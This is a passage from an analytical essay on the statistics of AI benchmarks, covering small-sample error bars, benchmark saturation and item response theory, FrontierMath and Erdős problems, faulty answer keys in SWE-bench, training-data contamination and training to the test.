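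A developer who tests several variants can avoid selection bias by choosing the best one on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Outsiders don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tried, at each level of correlation between them, with a published lead still statistically supported. With the correlations they consider plausible, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one lead was no longer supported if the developer had tried as few as three variants, while another, with z = 3.01, was still supported after every adjustment they showed.

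Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden attempts to matter. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support before any correction, and the median z was 0.17. Neighbours are bound to be close with 395 models in one table, but this means that moving up one place is almost never evidence that a model is better.

### Hard tests are small tests

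Difficult tasks are expensive to write, so tests made of them tend to be small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 annotated contracts that took an estimated $2 million of work by law students and experienced attorneys. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which had about 300 problems. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions, and one paper of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, has 15 problems. Tests built from tasks that take people many hours also tend to have few tasks.

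The hardest tier of FrontierMath now has 43 problems, so one answer moves the score by 2.3 points. Suppose model B solves every problem that model A solved, plus some others. In a paired test, five extra problems wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. Six would be just enough, so B needs a lead of 14 points even when it misses nothing that A solved.

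The usual error bars are also unreliable on tests like this. They assume that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, as the central limit theorem says, and they calculate the curve's width from the observed score. A model that solves all 43 problems therefore gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it would be certain to solve another 43. Wilson's interval, from 1927, instead calculates the standard error from each possible true success rate, and includes every rate for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors.

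| Problems solved out of 43 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 36.2% to 66.1% | 36.8% to 65.4% |
| 42 | 93.2% to 102.2% | 87.9% to 99.6% |
| 43 | 100% to 100% | 91.8% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues checked methods of calculating intervals on simulated tests where they knew the true value. With 100 tasks, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained that value 92.5 per cent of the time. They call the general failure of these intervals "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points but is fair for a model that gets 42 out of 43 tasks right.

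They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible and the model solved s of n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). If the model solved all the tasks in a 43-task test, the middle 95 per cent of that distribution runs from 92.0 to 99.9 per cent. The method also works for paired and clustered results, where good alternatives for small tests are hard to find, and it takes negligible computing time.

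It also gives the probability that B is better, which is what a customer is likely to want to know. If we assume at the start that every split of the disagreements between A and B is equally plausible, a split of 30 for B and 20 for A makes that probability about 92 per cent. That may well be enough to choose between two products at the same price, but it isn't enough to announce progress, especially if the developer picked B from several candidates.

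None of these methods makes 43 problems as informative as 2,000. Wang suggests that people tolerate tiny tests of agents because nobody can guess the answers. If a model solved an important open problem, one success would be enough evidence. But once models solve some of the problems some of the time, the usual statistical limits of small tests apply.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of how AI agents answer questions, ran each of its 41 items three times. It reports uncertainty of about 7 to 8 points either way, so it doesn't rank the systems. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the interval it gives for one system, 70.8 to 85.1 per cent, is what 123 independent answers would produce, and three attempts at the same question aren't independent. If the three attempts always agreed, there would effectively be only 41 results, and the uncertainty would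 be about 12 points.

### How often anyone reports the noise

These calculations are standard statistics, and free software can do them, yet only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* came with any statistical testing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that between 46 and 67 per cent reported uncertainty of any kind. The share that stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once was 16.7 per cent according to human coders and 20.0 per cent according to two AI models.

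No comparable count seems to exist for system cards, the reports that companies publish with their new models. Miller praises Meta's report on Llama 3 as a notable exception because it included intervals, but he points out that they are probably too narrow for reading tests, where the report ignored the clusters, and too wide for some others. The intervals were also unpaired, so readers couldn't use them for the most sensitive comparison.

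### Asking fewer questions

A tester who could predict which of the 500 tasks would separate the two versions could skip most of the others. Adaptive tests do this for people. If a candidate gets a question right, the next one is harder, so candidates spend little time on questions that are far too easy or too difficult. The tester has to choose tasks based on how earlier models did, because picking tasks that B is known to win would bias the result in B's favor.

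Stanford's *Evaluating AI language models just got more effective and efficient* describes a system that uses language models to estimate how difficult each question is. In tests on 22 datasets and 172 models, the system cut the cost of evaluation by half, and in some cases by more than 80 per cent.

The savings from adaptive testing depend on good estimates of question difficulty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which rankings became unstable because difficulty was estimated from few models, or from models that were too alike. Wang adds that when results vary a lot from run to run, a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal, however well they are chosen. An adaptive test also needs a bank of questions at the right level of difficulty. It saves the most on large collections of fairly easy questions, and much less on a small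 set like FrontierMath's 43 problems, where few can be left out.

### What money can't fix

Extra runs are the simplest thing to buy, and they remove run-to-run noise almost completely. Extra tasks remove the remaining noise, but they are expensive. CUAD's contracts cost about $3,900 each. At that price, going from 500 tasks to the 1,950 needed to detect a two-point gain would cost another $5.7 million, and detecting a one-point gain would take about $29 million. A large AI company could afford this, so a lot of the uncertainty about small upgrades remains because nobody has chosen to pay to remove it.

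Some tasks can't be bought. A contest sets only so many problems a year, and more tasks from the same 12 software projects add less and less information. This shortage gets worse as systems improve because, as Esposito and Zhang argue, the supply of sufficiently hard tasks shrinks, while the number needed to detect a given gain may stay much the same.

Adding tasks also does not reduce errors that all the tasks share. If a language model grades the answers and favours B's style, it will keep doing so however many tasks are added. In Anand's formula for the variance, judges' preferences for particular systems contribute σ²_sj/n_j, which depends on the number of judges, n_j, but not on the number of tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that 95 per cent intervals that ignored such errors contained the right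 value less often as the data grew, because they became narrower without moving closer to it.

Picking the best of 27 variants by their test scores tends to inflate the chosen variant's score. A thousand more tasks would shrink that inflation, but a customer still couldn't tell how much remained. The developer already has the missing information and could say how many variants it tried, or it could let somebody else test the chosen variant on new tasks. Disclosing the number would take almost no effort, though it might make the new version look less impressive.

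## How a fixed test stops telling models apart

Adding tasks makes a test more precise only if the models have some chance of failing them. A task that both versions always solve adds nothing to the comparison, and a benchmark contains more of these tasks as models improve. Eventually the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the leading systems all score too close to the ceiling to be distinguished.

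### How much one task can reveal

Exam designers have a theory of this, called item response theory. It places each system's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on the same scale, and gives the chance of success as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The plot of P against ability is an S-shaped curve called the item response curve. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises at that point. On a multiple-choice item, the curve starts at the success rate of guessing instead of zero, but we can ignore that here.

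Suppose a new version is slightly more able than the old one, by δ. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), so the new version's chance of success is higher by about aP(1 − P)δ. The result of a single attempt varies randomly with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the gain by this noise and squaring gives a²P(1 − P)δ². Statisticians call the part in front of δ² the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P).

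Information adds across independent items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. The next table assumes 500 equally difficult tasks with a = 1, and a new version whose ability is 0.5 higher.

| Old version's success rate | Information per task | Extra tasks the new version solves | Tasks needed to match 500 at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
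| 50% | 0.25 | 61 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 18 | about 1,400 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2 | about 12,600 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 0.2 | about 125,000 |

The improvement in ability is the same in every row. Random variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gain does. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the models solve 1 per cent of the time is as uninformative as one they solve 99 per cent of the time.

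Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Version A's score of 400 out of 500 could come from 350 tasks it solves 99 per cent of the time, 100 it solves half the time, and 50 it solves 7 per cent of the time. The total information would then be 31.7, and the middle 100 tasks would supply 79 per cent of it. Suppose a much later version solves those 100 tasks 99 per cent of the time. The same gain in ability would raise its success rate on the hardest 50 from 7 to 88 per cent and its overall score to nearly 99 per cent. The total information would fall to 6.2, and the hardest 50 tasks would supply 84 per cent of it.

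### Sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common saturation is and what delays it. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, it calls the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model might still score higher.

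Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in their study reached that level.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of tasks with its square root so that the few enormous benchmarks in the sample don't dominate. A 500-task benchmark therefore counts as if it had about 22 tasks. If the best model scored 90 per cent on it and the fifth 85, the index would be 0.77, which is high. With all 500 tasks counted, the index would be 0.003, in the lowest of the study's five categories, and the gap would be significant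 in an ordinary unpaired test. When they used the full number of tasks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same category. So the study is more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out half of the definition. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models that tie at 30 per cent get the same index value as five that tie at 100 per cent.

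Several popular safeguards made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age, which is the most encouraging result for benchmark designers. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the index includes the number of tasks.

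The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9 per cent among those under two years old to 54.5 per cent among those over five. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in the analysis of all the factors together.

The study's most surprising claim is that keeping the test questions private doesn't help prevent saturation. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to show much either way. If privacy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would still escape saturation by luck about one time in 14, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that privacy works.

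### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath and keeps its problems unpublished. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, made up of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems then in use. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

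In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven because of errors, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name "saturates" the corrected set with a score of 98 per cent. The accompanying table gives 97.6 per cent, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out.

| Model | Score | Version of Tier 4 | P(1 − P) |
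|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% | original | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72.5% | corrected | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected | 0.02 |

The last column treats all the problems as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide to how informative the benchmark was for each model. The two GPT-5.5 scores come from the agency Digital Applied (2026). If they are right, correcting the test roughly doubled that model's score and accounts for a large part of the apparent rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent. The rise from 72.5 to 97.6 per cent, though, was on the same set of problems, and it leaves only 2.4 points to gain.

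Astra missed about one problem on Tier 4, so a successor that solved everything would lead by only about one. A paired test requires a lead of at least six for a significant difference, so Tier 4 can't show that any future model is better than Astra. It can still reveal a decline, because a successor that failed six problems that Astra solved, and gained none, would be significantly worse. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep running saturated tests.

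Akhtar and colleagues note that models that saturate a valid test have mastered the task. The test has done its job, but writing the next one is difficult.

### The price of new items

Esposito and Zhang argue that writing the next test will keep getting more expensive. Their model divides the noise in a score by B, the benchmark's validity. When B falls, the same score says less about quality. They define B as a sum over items, to which each item contributes

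weight × φ(difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure).

Here φ can be any function with a single peak at zero, such as P(1 − P). Exposure runs from 0 to 1 according to how predictable the item has become, either because it leaked or because developers trained for that kind of question. This premise is standard in test theory, and it explains why a tenth of the tasks in the 500-task example ended up providing most of the information.

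The next premise is that writing harder items requires more expertise. Esposito and Zhang think that the writer of a frontier item must know a field deeply, understand how current models fail, and defend an answer that other experts may dispute. Few people can do all three, and hiring thousands of less expert writers mostly produces more items that the models already solve.

They then assume that the minimum cost C of producing an item rises with its difficulty at an increasing rate (C′ > 0 and C″ > 0). A useful item has to be about as difficult as the frontier models can handle, so replacing one costs roughly C(frontier capability), and this cost accelerates as models improve. Private producers will also spend too little on replacements, because they capture only part of the benefit a valid benchmark gives others.

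Most of this seems right to me only up to the accelerating cost, which Esposito and Zhang assume and never estimate.

The evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. Among more than 1,000 workers, the premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter.

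That finding supports the claim that skilled evaluators are scarce, but it is weak evidence for the shape of the cost curve. It compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter, and two points can't show whether a line bends. The data measure hourly pay, whereas the model uses cost per item, which depends on how many hours an item takes and how many drafts are too easy. A large AI company can also afford a premium of 28 points. Finally, micro1 sells this kind of labour, so it gains if buyers believe that expert evaluators are rare and worth paying more for.

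The word "faster" is also a problem because difficulty has no natural unit, so stretching or squeezing the scale can turn an accelerating cost curve into a straight one. In practice, it matters whether the cost of replacing items grows faster than the money available for it, and the model doesn't cover that. New items will plausibly cost more than old ones, but nobody has shown that the cost will outgrow the budget.

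### Problems that nobody has solved

Some extremely hard test items cost almost nothing to write because mathematicians have already posed them. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, made a benchmark from 68 of his conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 then unsolved.

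There is no answer key, so the model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a separate program checks every step of the proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

This weakens the premise that a hard test needs expensive experts, at least in mathematics. A public library already had Lean versions of 50 of the conjectures, and an AI system translated the other 18 for review. Not all tests of this type are so cheap. Payments to mathematicians are the main cost of a sister benchmark of unsolved problems, each with its own checking program, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page. With the Erdős problems, more of the expense is in running the test, which cost roughly $20,000 for Astra.

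Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, so the benchmark, though far from saturated, was too hard to rank those four. At Astra's success rate of 3 per cent, P(1 − P) is about 0.03, so by this rough measure the new benchmark was hardly more informative about Astra than the saturated Tier 4 was.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with bigger budgets and different settings, which brought the total cost to more than $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two attempts out of four, and two more in one out of three each. It solved none of 56 others in a total of 172 attempts. At Astra's level, nearly all the conjectures were therefore either reliably solvable or apparently out of reach, with only three in between.

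By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. None of the models it had tested by then had training data that recent. But if all 17 are dropped, 51 will remain, and the benchmark would lose its most informative problems first, because the ones dropped would be those that somebody could solve.

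A score on FrontierMath Erdős also mixes two skills, finding a proof and writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model could therefore make a real discovery and still score zero. The 68 conjectures are also not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea about such sets might conceivably settle all seven.

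Still, a solved conjecture is direct evidence that a model has done something no person had managed, which no exam score can provide. The approach is hard to copy outside mathematics. Law and medicine, for example, have plenty of open questions, but no program can check the answers.

### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

Testers can also try to learn more from the items that models already solve. Two models may get the same pass mark for fixing a bug, even if one took three sensible steps and the other spent an hour on wrong turns. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder tasks.

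The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They took the models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of models from the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They set the other tasks aside and fitted item response curves to them to measure each model's true ability.

A language model then compared two correct transcripts of the same saturated task and judged which came from the more capable model. It compared each pair in both orders. Some pairs came from two reference models whose abilities the researchers already knew. They used these pairs to work out how strongly the judge's preferences tracked real differences in ability, and then used that relationship to place the new models on the scale.

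Across 16 new models and four fields, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Two other methods did much worse. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave a squared error of 1.01, and using features such as length and writing style gave 0.86.

However, the baseline was easy to beat. Every model had solved all the visible tasks, so their scores were identical, and the baseline predicted no progress because it assigned each new model the average ability of the older ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. The advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26.

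Even in coding, the typical error was almost 0.4. The eight coding models from early 2026 ranged from about 0.9 to 1.9 on the study's overall ability scale, so the method could probably tell the best from the worst but not separate models with similar scores. It is therefore more useful for roughly estimating what a model can do than for confirming a small upgrade, even if the judge is unbiased.

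The method failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The squared error was 0.24 for three models of the older type but 6.20 for five reasoning models, because the judge placed the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. The relationship between a transcript's appearance and its model's ability had changed, and this could not be seen from the older reference models.

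An ordinary improvement leaves that relationship more or less intact, and the method did work for models that were simply stronger than the reference models. In a separate coding test, it also beat the baseline on all six closed commercial models with their reasoning hidden. But researchers have to recalibrate it whenever a new kind of model appears, which requires reference models whose abilities they have measured on tasks that aren't yet saturated. Transcripts can therefore keep a set of hard tasks useful for longer, but they don't remove the need for hard tasks.

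## Wrong answer keys, leaked items and training to the test

Item response curves describe how a model does on a task, assuming the test recognises a correct answer. Suppose 25 of our 500 tasks have faulty marking that rejects every correct answer, and the other 475 are sound.

| Success rate on the sound tasks | Reported score | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
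| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

A weak system fails so many sound tasks that 25 more failures hardly matter. The system in the last row fails fewer than ten sound tasks, so a developer who studies its failures to decide what to improve will mostly be studying mistakes in the test.

If every system fails these tasks, they only shrink each lead by a twentieth. But a system that has learned the expected answers can pass them, and ten such passes would equal B's whole lead.

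### What the audits found

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real bug report and the code from before the fix. It solves the task if its code passes hidden tests, including the ones from the project's own fix. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI therefore audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task hadn't specified. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear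 in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't mentioned. For example, one project had fixed three bugs at once, but the task described only one.

The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that models often failed, and those tasks are more likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. The 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of all 500. The true share may be higher, since this audit didn't cover the other 362.

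Some models pass these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9 to 80.9. The rise could still be real, because earlier models may have passed many of the same tasks, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of all 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate team of engineers judged 249 to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who independently checked the full set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks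 are unsolvable.

Models can pass some of the "broken" tasks. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review rejected 200 tasks, which leaves 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the rejected ones. About 30 of the 200 were mainly too lenient, so at least 26 of the passes were on tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. The model may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have memorised the solutions.

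Benchmarks written by experts can have these faults too. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which professional mathematicians had written and vetted. In June it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 per cent.

The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A study of medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026), had a similar result. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answers in the key without seeing how any model had responded, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, rechecked every answer it flagged. They agreed that 125 questions were bad. Removing these raised all twelve models' scores by two or three points, and only two models,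 which had been tied, changed order. Where the four leading models had disagreed, most of the bad questions were ambiguous, and only four of 60 had a plainly wrong key. No doctor had yet confirmed the verdicts.

As with ImageNet, the rankings were more reliable than the scores. A lead as small as ten tasks is less certain to hold, especially if the tests also pass incorrect solutions. Auditors who start from failed tasks will tend to miss these errors. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8 per cent of the repairs that passed were incorrect. If A passed 400 tasks and B passed 410, but 6 per cent of A's passes and 9 per cent of B's were wrong, A would have 376 real solutions and B 373.

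### How the answers get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench, because the benchmark's bug reports and repairs come from public projects whose code many AI developers train on. The bug reports themselves can also contain the solution. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a manual check of 251 repairs by an early system based on GPT-4. In about a third of these cases, the bug report had included the complete solution.

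Developers usually look for test items in their training data by searching for identical strings of words or characters, but this misses reworded copies. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes several ways such copies arise. Someone may disguise the items, people may paraphrase them in online discussions, or a developer may train on another model's output that happens to resemble the benchmark.

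Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common reworded copies of test items are in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched all of the later training data and a 1 per cent sample of the earlier, much larger part. For each test item, they retrieved the most similar passages and used a language model to judge whether learning to solve each passage would be enough to solve the item.

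They found at least one such passage for 76 per cent of the programming contest problems in CodeForces and for every short Python exercise in MBPP. The best standard filter they tried removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces copies. They also found exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and the Olmo team has since removed those copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how reworded copies of test items affect scores by training three small models on 10,000 examples each. In one version of the training data, 500 of the examples were reworded items from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on this version scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR, whose items they hadn't seen, than models trained without the reworded items. Dropping known leaked items from the score therefore doesn't remove the whole effect.

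It is less clear how much of this should be called contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might include. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55 to 67 per cent, which looks like ordinary learning. With MuSR, Olmo's score on a related test of detective puzzles didn't improve, but it was close to chance, so the result is weak evidence that Olmo had learned nothing general. Part of the gap for Olmo also arose because the clean version got worse during training. The study shows convincingly that the filters fail, but it can't show how much leakage has inflated the scores of leading models, whose training data outsiders can't search.

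### Looking for leaks from outside

Even a developer who checks carefully may miss leaked items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 new training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact matches, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a check doesn't cover what the underlying model learned before the new tasks were added. Outsiders usually can't see any of the training data, so they have to infer leaks from how the model behaves.

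The most direct way to detect a leaked item is to see whether the model can recite the answer. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its solution, plus 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three of the models being tested reproduced details of some tasks.

The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's ID, Gemini wrote out the exact new rule for valid usernames with the right line numbers, which is hard to explain except by memory. Claude quoted a comment from the code, but the comment was in lines that the repair deleted, so any model taking the test could have read it in the code supplied. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recall, so the examples show exposure but not how much it raised scores.

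A model can also benefit from partial memorization. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a vague recollection that the parameter had appeared in a software version "around 4.1 or 4.2". *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tries to detect such memory by revealing the bug report piece by piece, without the code, and recording whether the model can name the right files, describe the logic of the repair or reproduce the actual lines. Naming a file is ambiguous evidence, though, because a model could infer the file from broader knowledge of the project.

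Another method is to write new items of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In one study cited by *What's in a Benchmark?*, models such as OpenAI's o3-mini repaired most of the bugs in SWE-bench but did worse on bugs from outside it. The outside bugs may be harder, so a lower score doesn't prove a leak. There is stronger evidence of one if one model's score falls much further than another's. This method also misses the kind of gain Spiesberger and colleagues found, because training on reworded items would raise scores on the new items too.

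Testers can avoid writing new items by comparing a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends. This has the same problem with difficulty, and it often relies on very few items. For a model that solves 80 per cent of AIME problems, scores on two 15-problem papers would have to differ by about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for signs that leaks had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME and found no clear evidence. Contamination is common, but it does not necessarily explain every high score.

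Wrong answer keys can help detect leaked items and training to the test, because a model that agrees with them unusually often may have learned them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the pattern of models' responses to flag items that might be mislabelled. Of the flagged items, 81 per cent were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Land considers this consistent with contamination or with tuning to that benchmark. The method needs a benchmark with enough errors, so it may not work on carefully designed ones.

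Statistical detectors that look for traces of memorised text are the least reassuring option for current systems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that these detectors often do little better than chance on models that reason at length, so a clean result is very weak evidence that such a model has not memorised the test items.

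### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without any leaked items by training it on tasks of the same type. Schools do this when they give pupils old exam papers, and few people call it cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this practice "training on the test task" and shows that it can explain why one model appears better than another.

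They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to mention such practices in their reports. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To allow for the newer models' greater computing power, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in the main stage of training, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, and then rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The term of interest is θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

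| | θ before extra practice | θ after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The second column shows the results after every model received the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

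The practice did not make all models look alike, since computing power still predicted the scores very closely. Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation for the newer models' advantage on MMLU, given an experiment on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and the newer models had no significant advantage on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, an advantage about as large as on MMLU appeared, so the newer models had apparently got better at multiple-choice tests.

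This practice is still useful to a customer who wants answers today, since an untrained model's hidden potential is no help to them. But the result undermines a claim that the newer models had learned more from the same computing power. More generally, Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers could bring all common tasks into training, so that nobody needs the model to cope with unfamiliar ones. The models would then be useful, but their scores on familiar tasks would be weak evidence of how well they handle new ones.

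Training for one test can also raise scores on that test without raising them on others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that training models on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, raised their scores on Arena-style tests but had little or no effect on their MMLU scores.

Giving models equal practice on a test seems to make their rankings more consistent across tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts each model to a test without a separate set of training examples. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, differed considerably before this adaptation and agreed much more afterwards. Outsiders can easily do this only with models that developers release for further training, which excludes many of the strongest.

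### Who holds the questions

The usual remedy for leaks is to keep the test private, although Akhtar and colleagues had too few private benchmarks to show whether this delays saturation. OpenAI now favours tests like GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers mark the answers, though it concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Keeping a test private also means that readers have to trust whoever holds the questions, instead of trusting that the questions stayed out of the training data.

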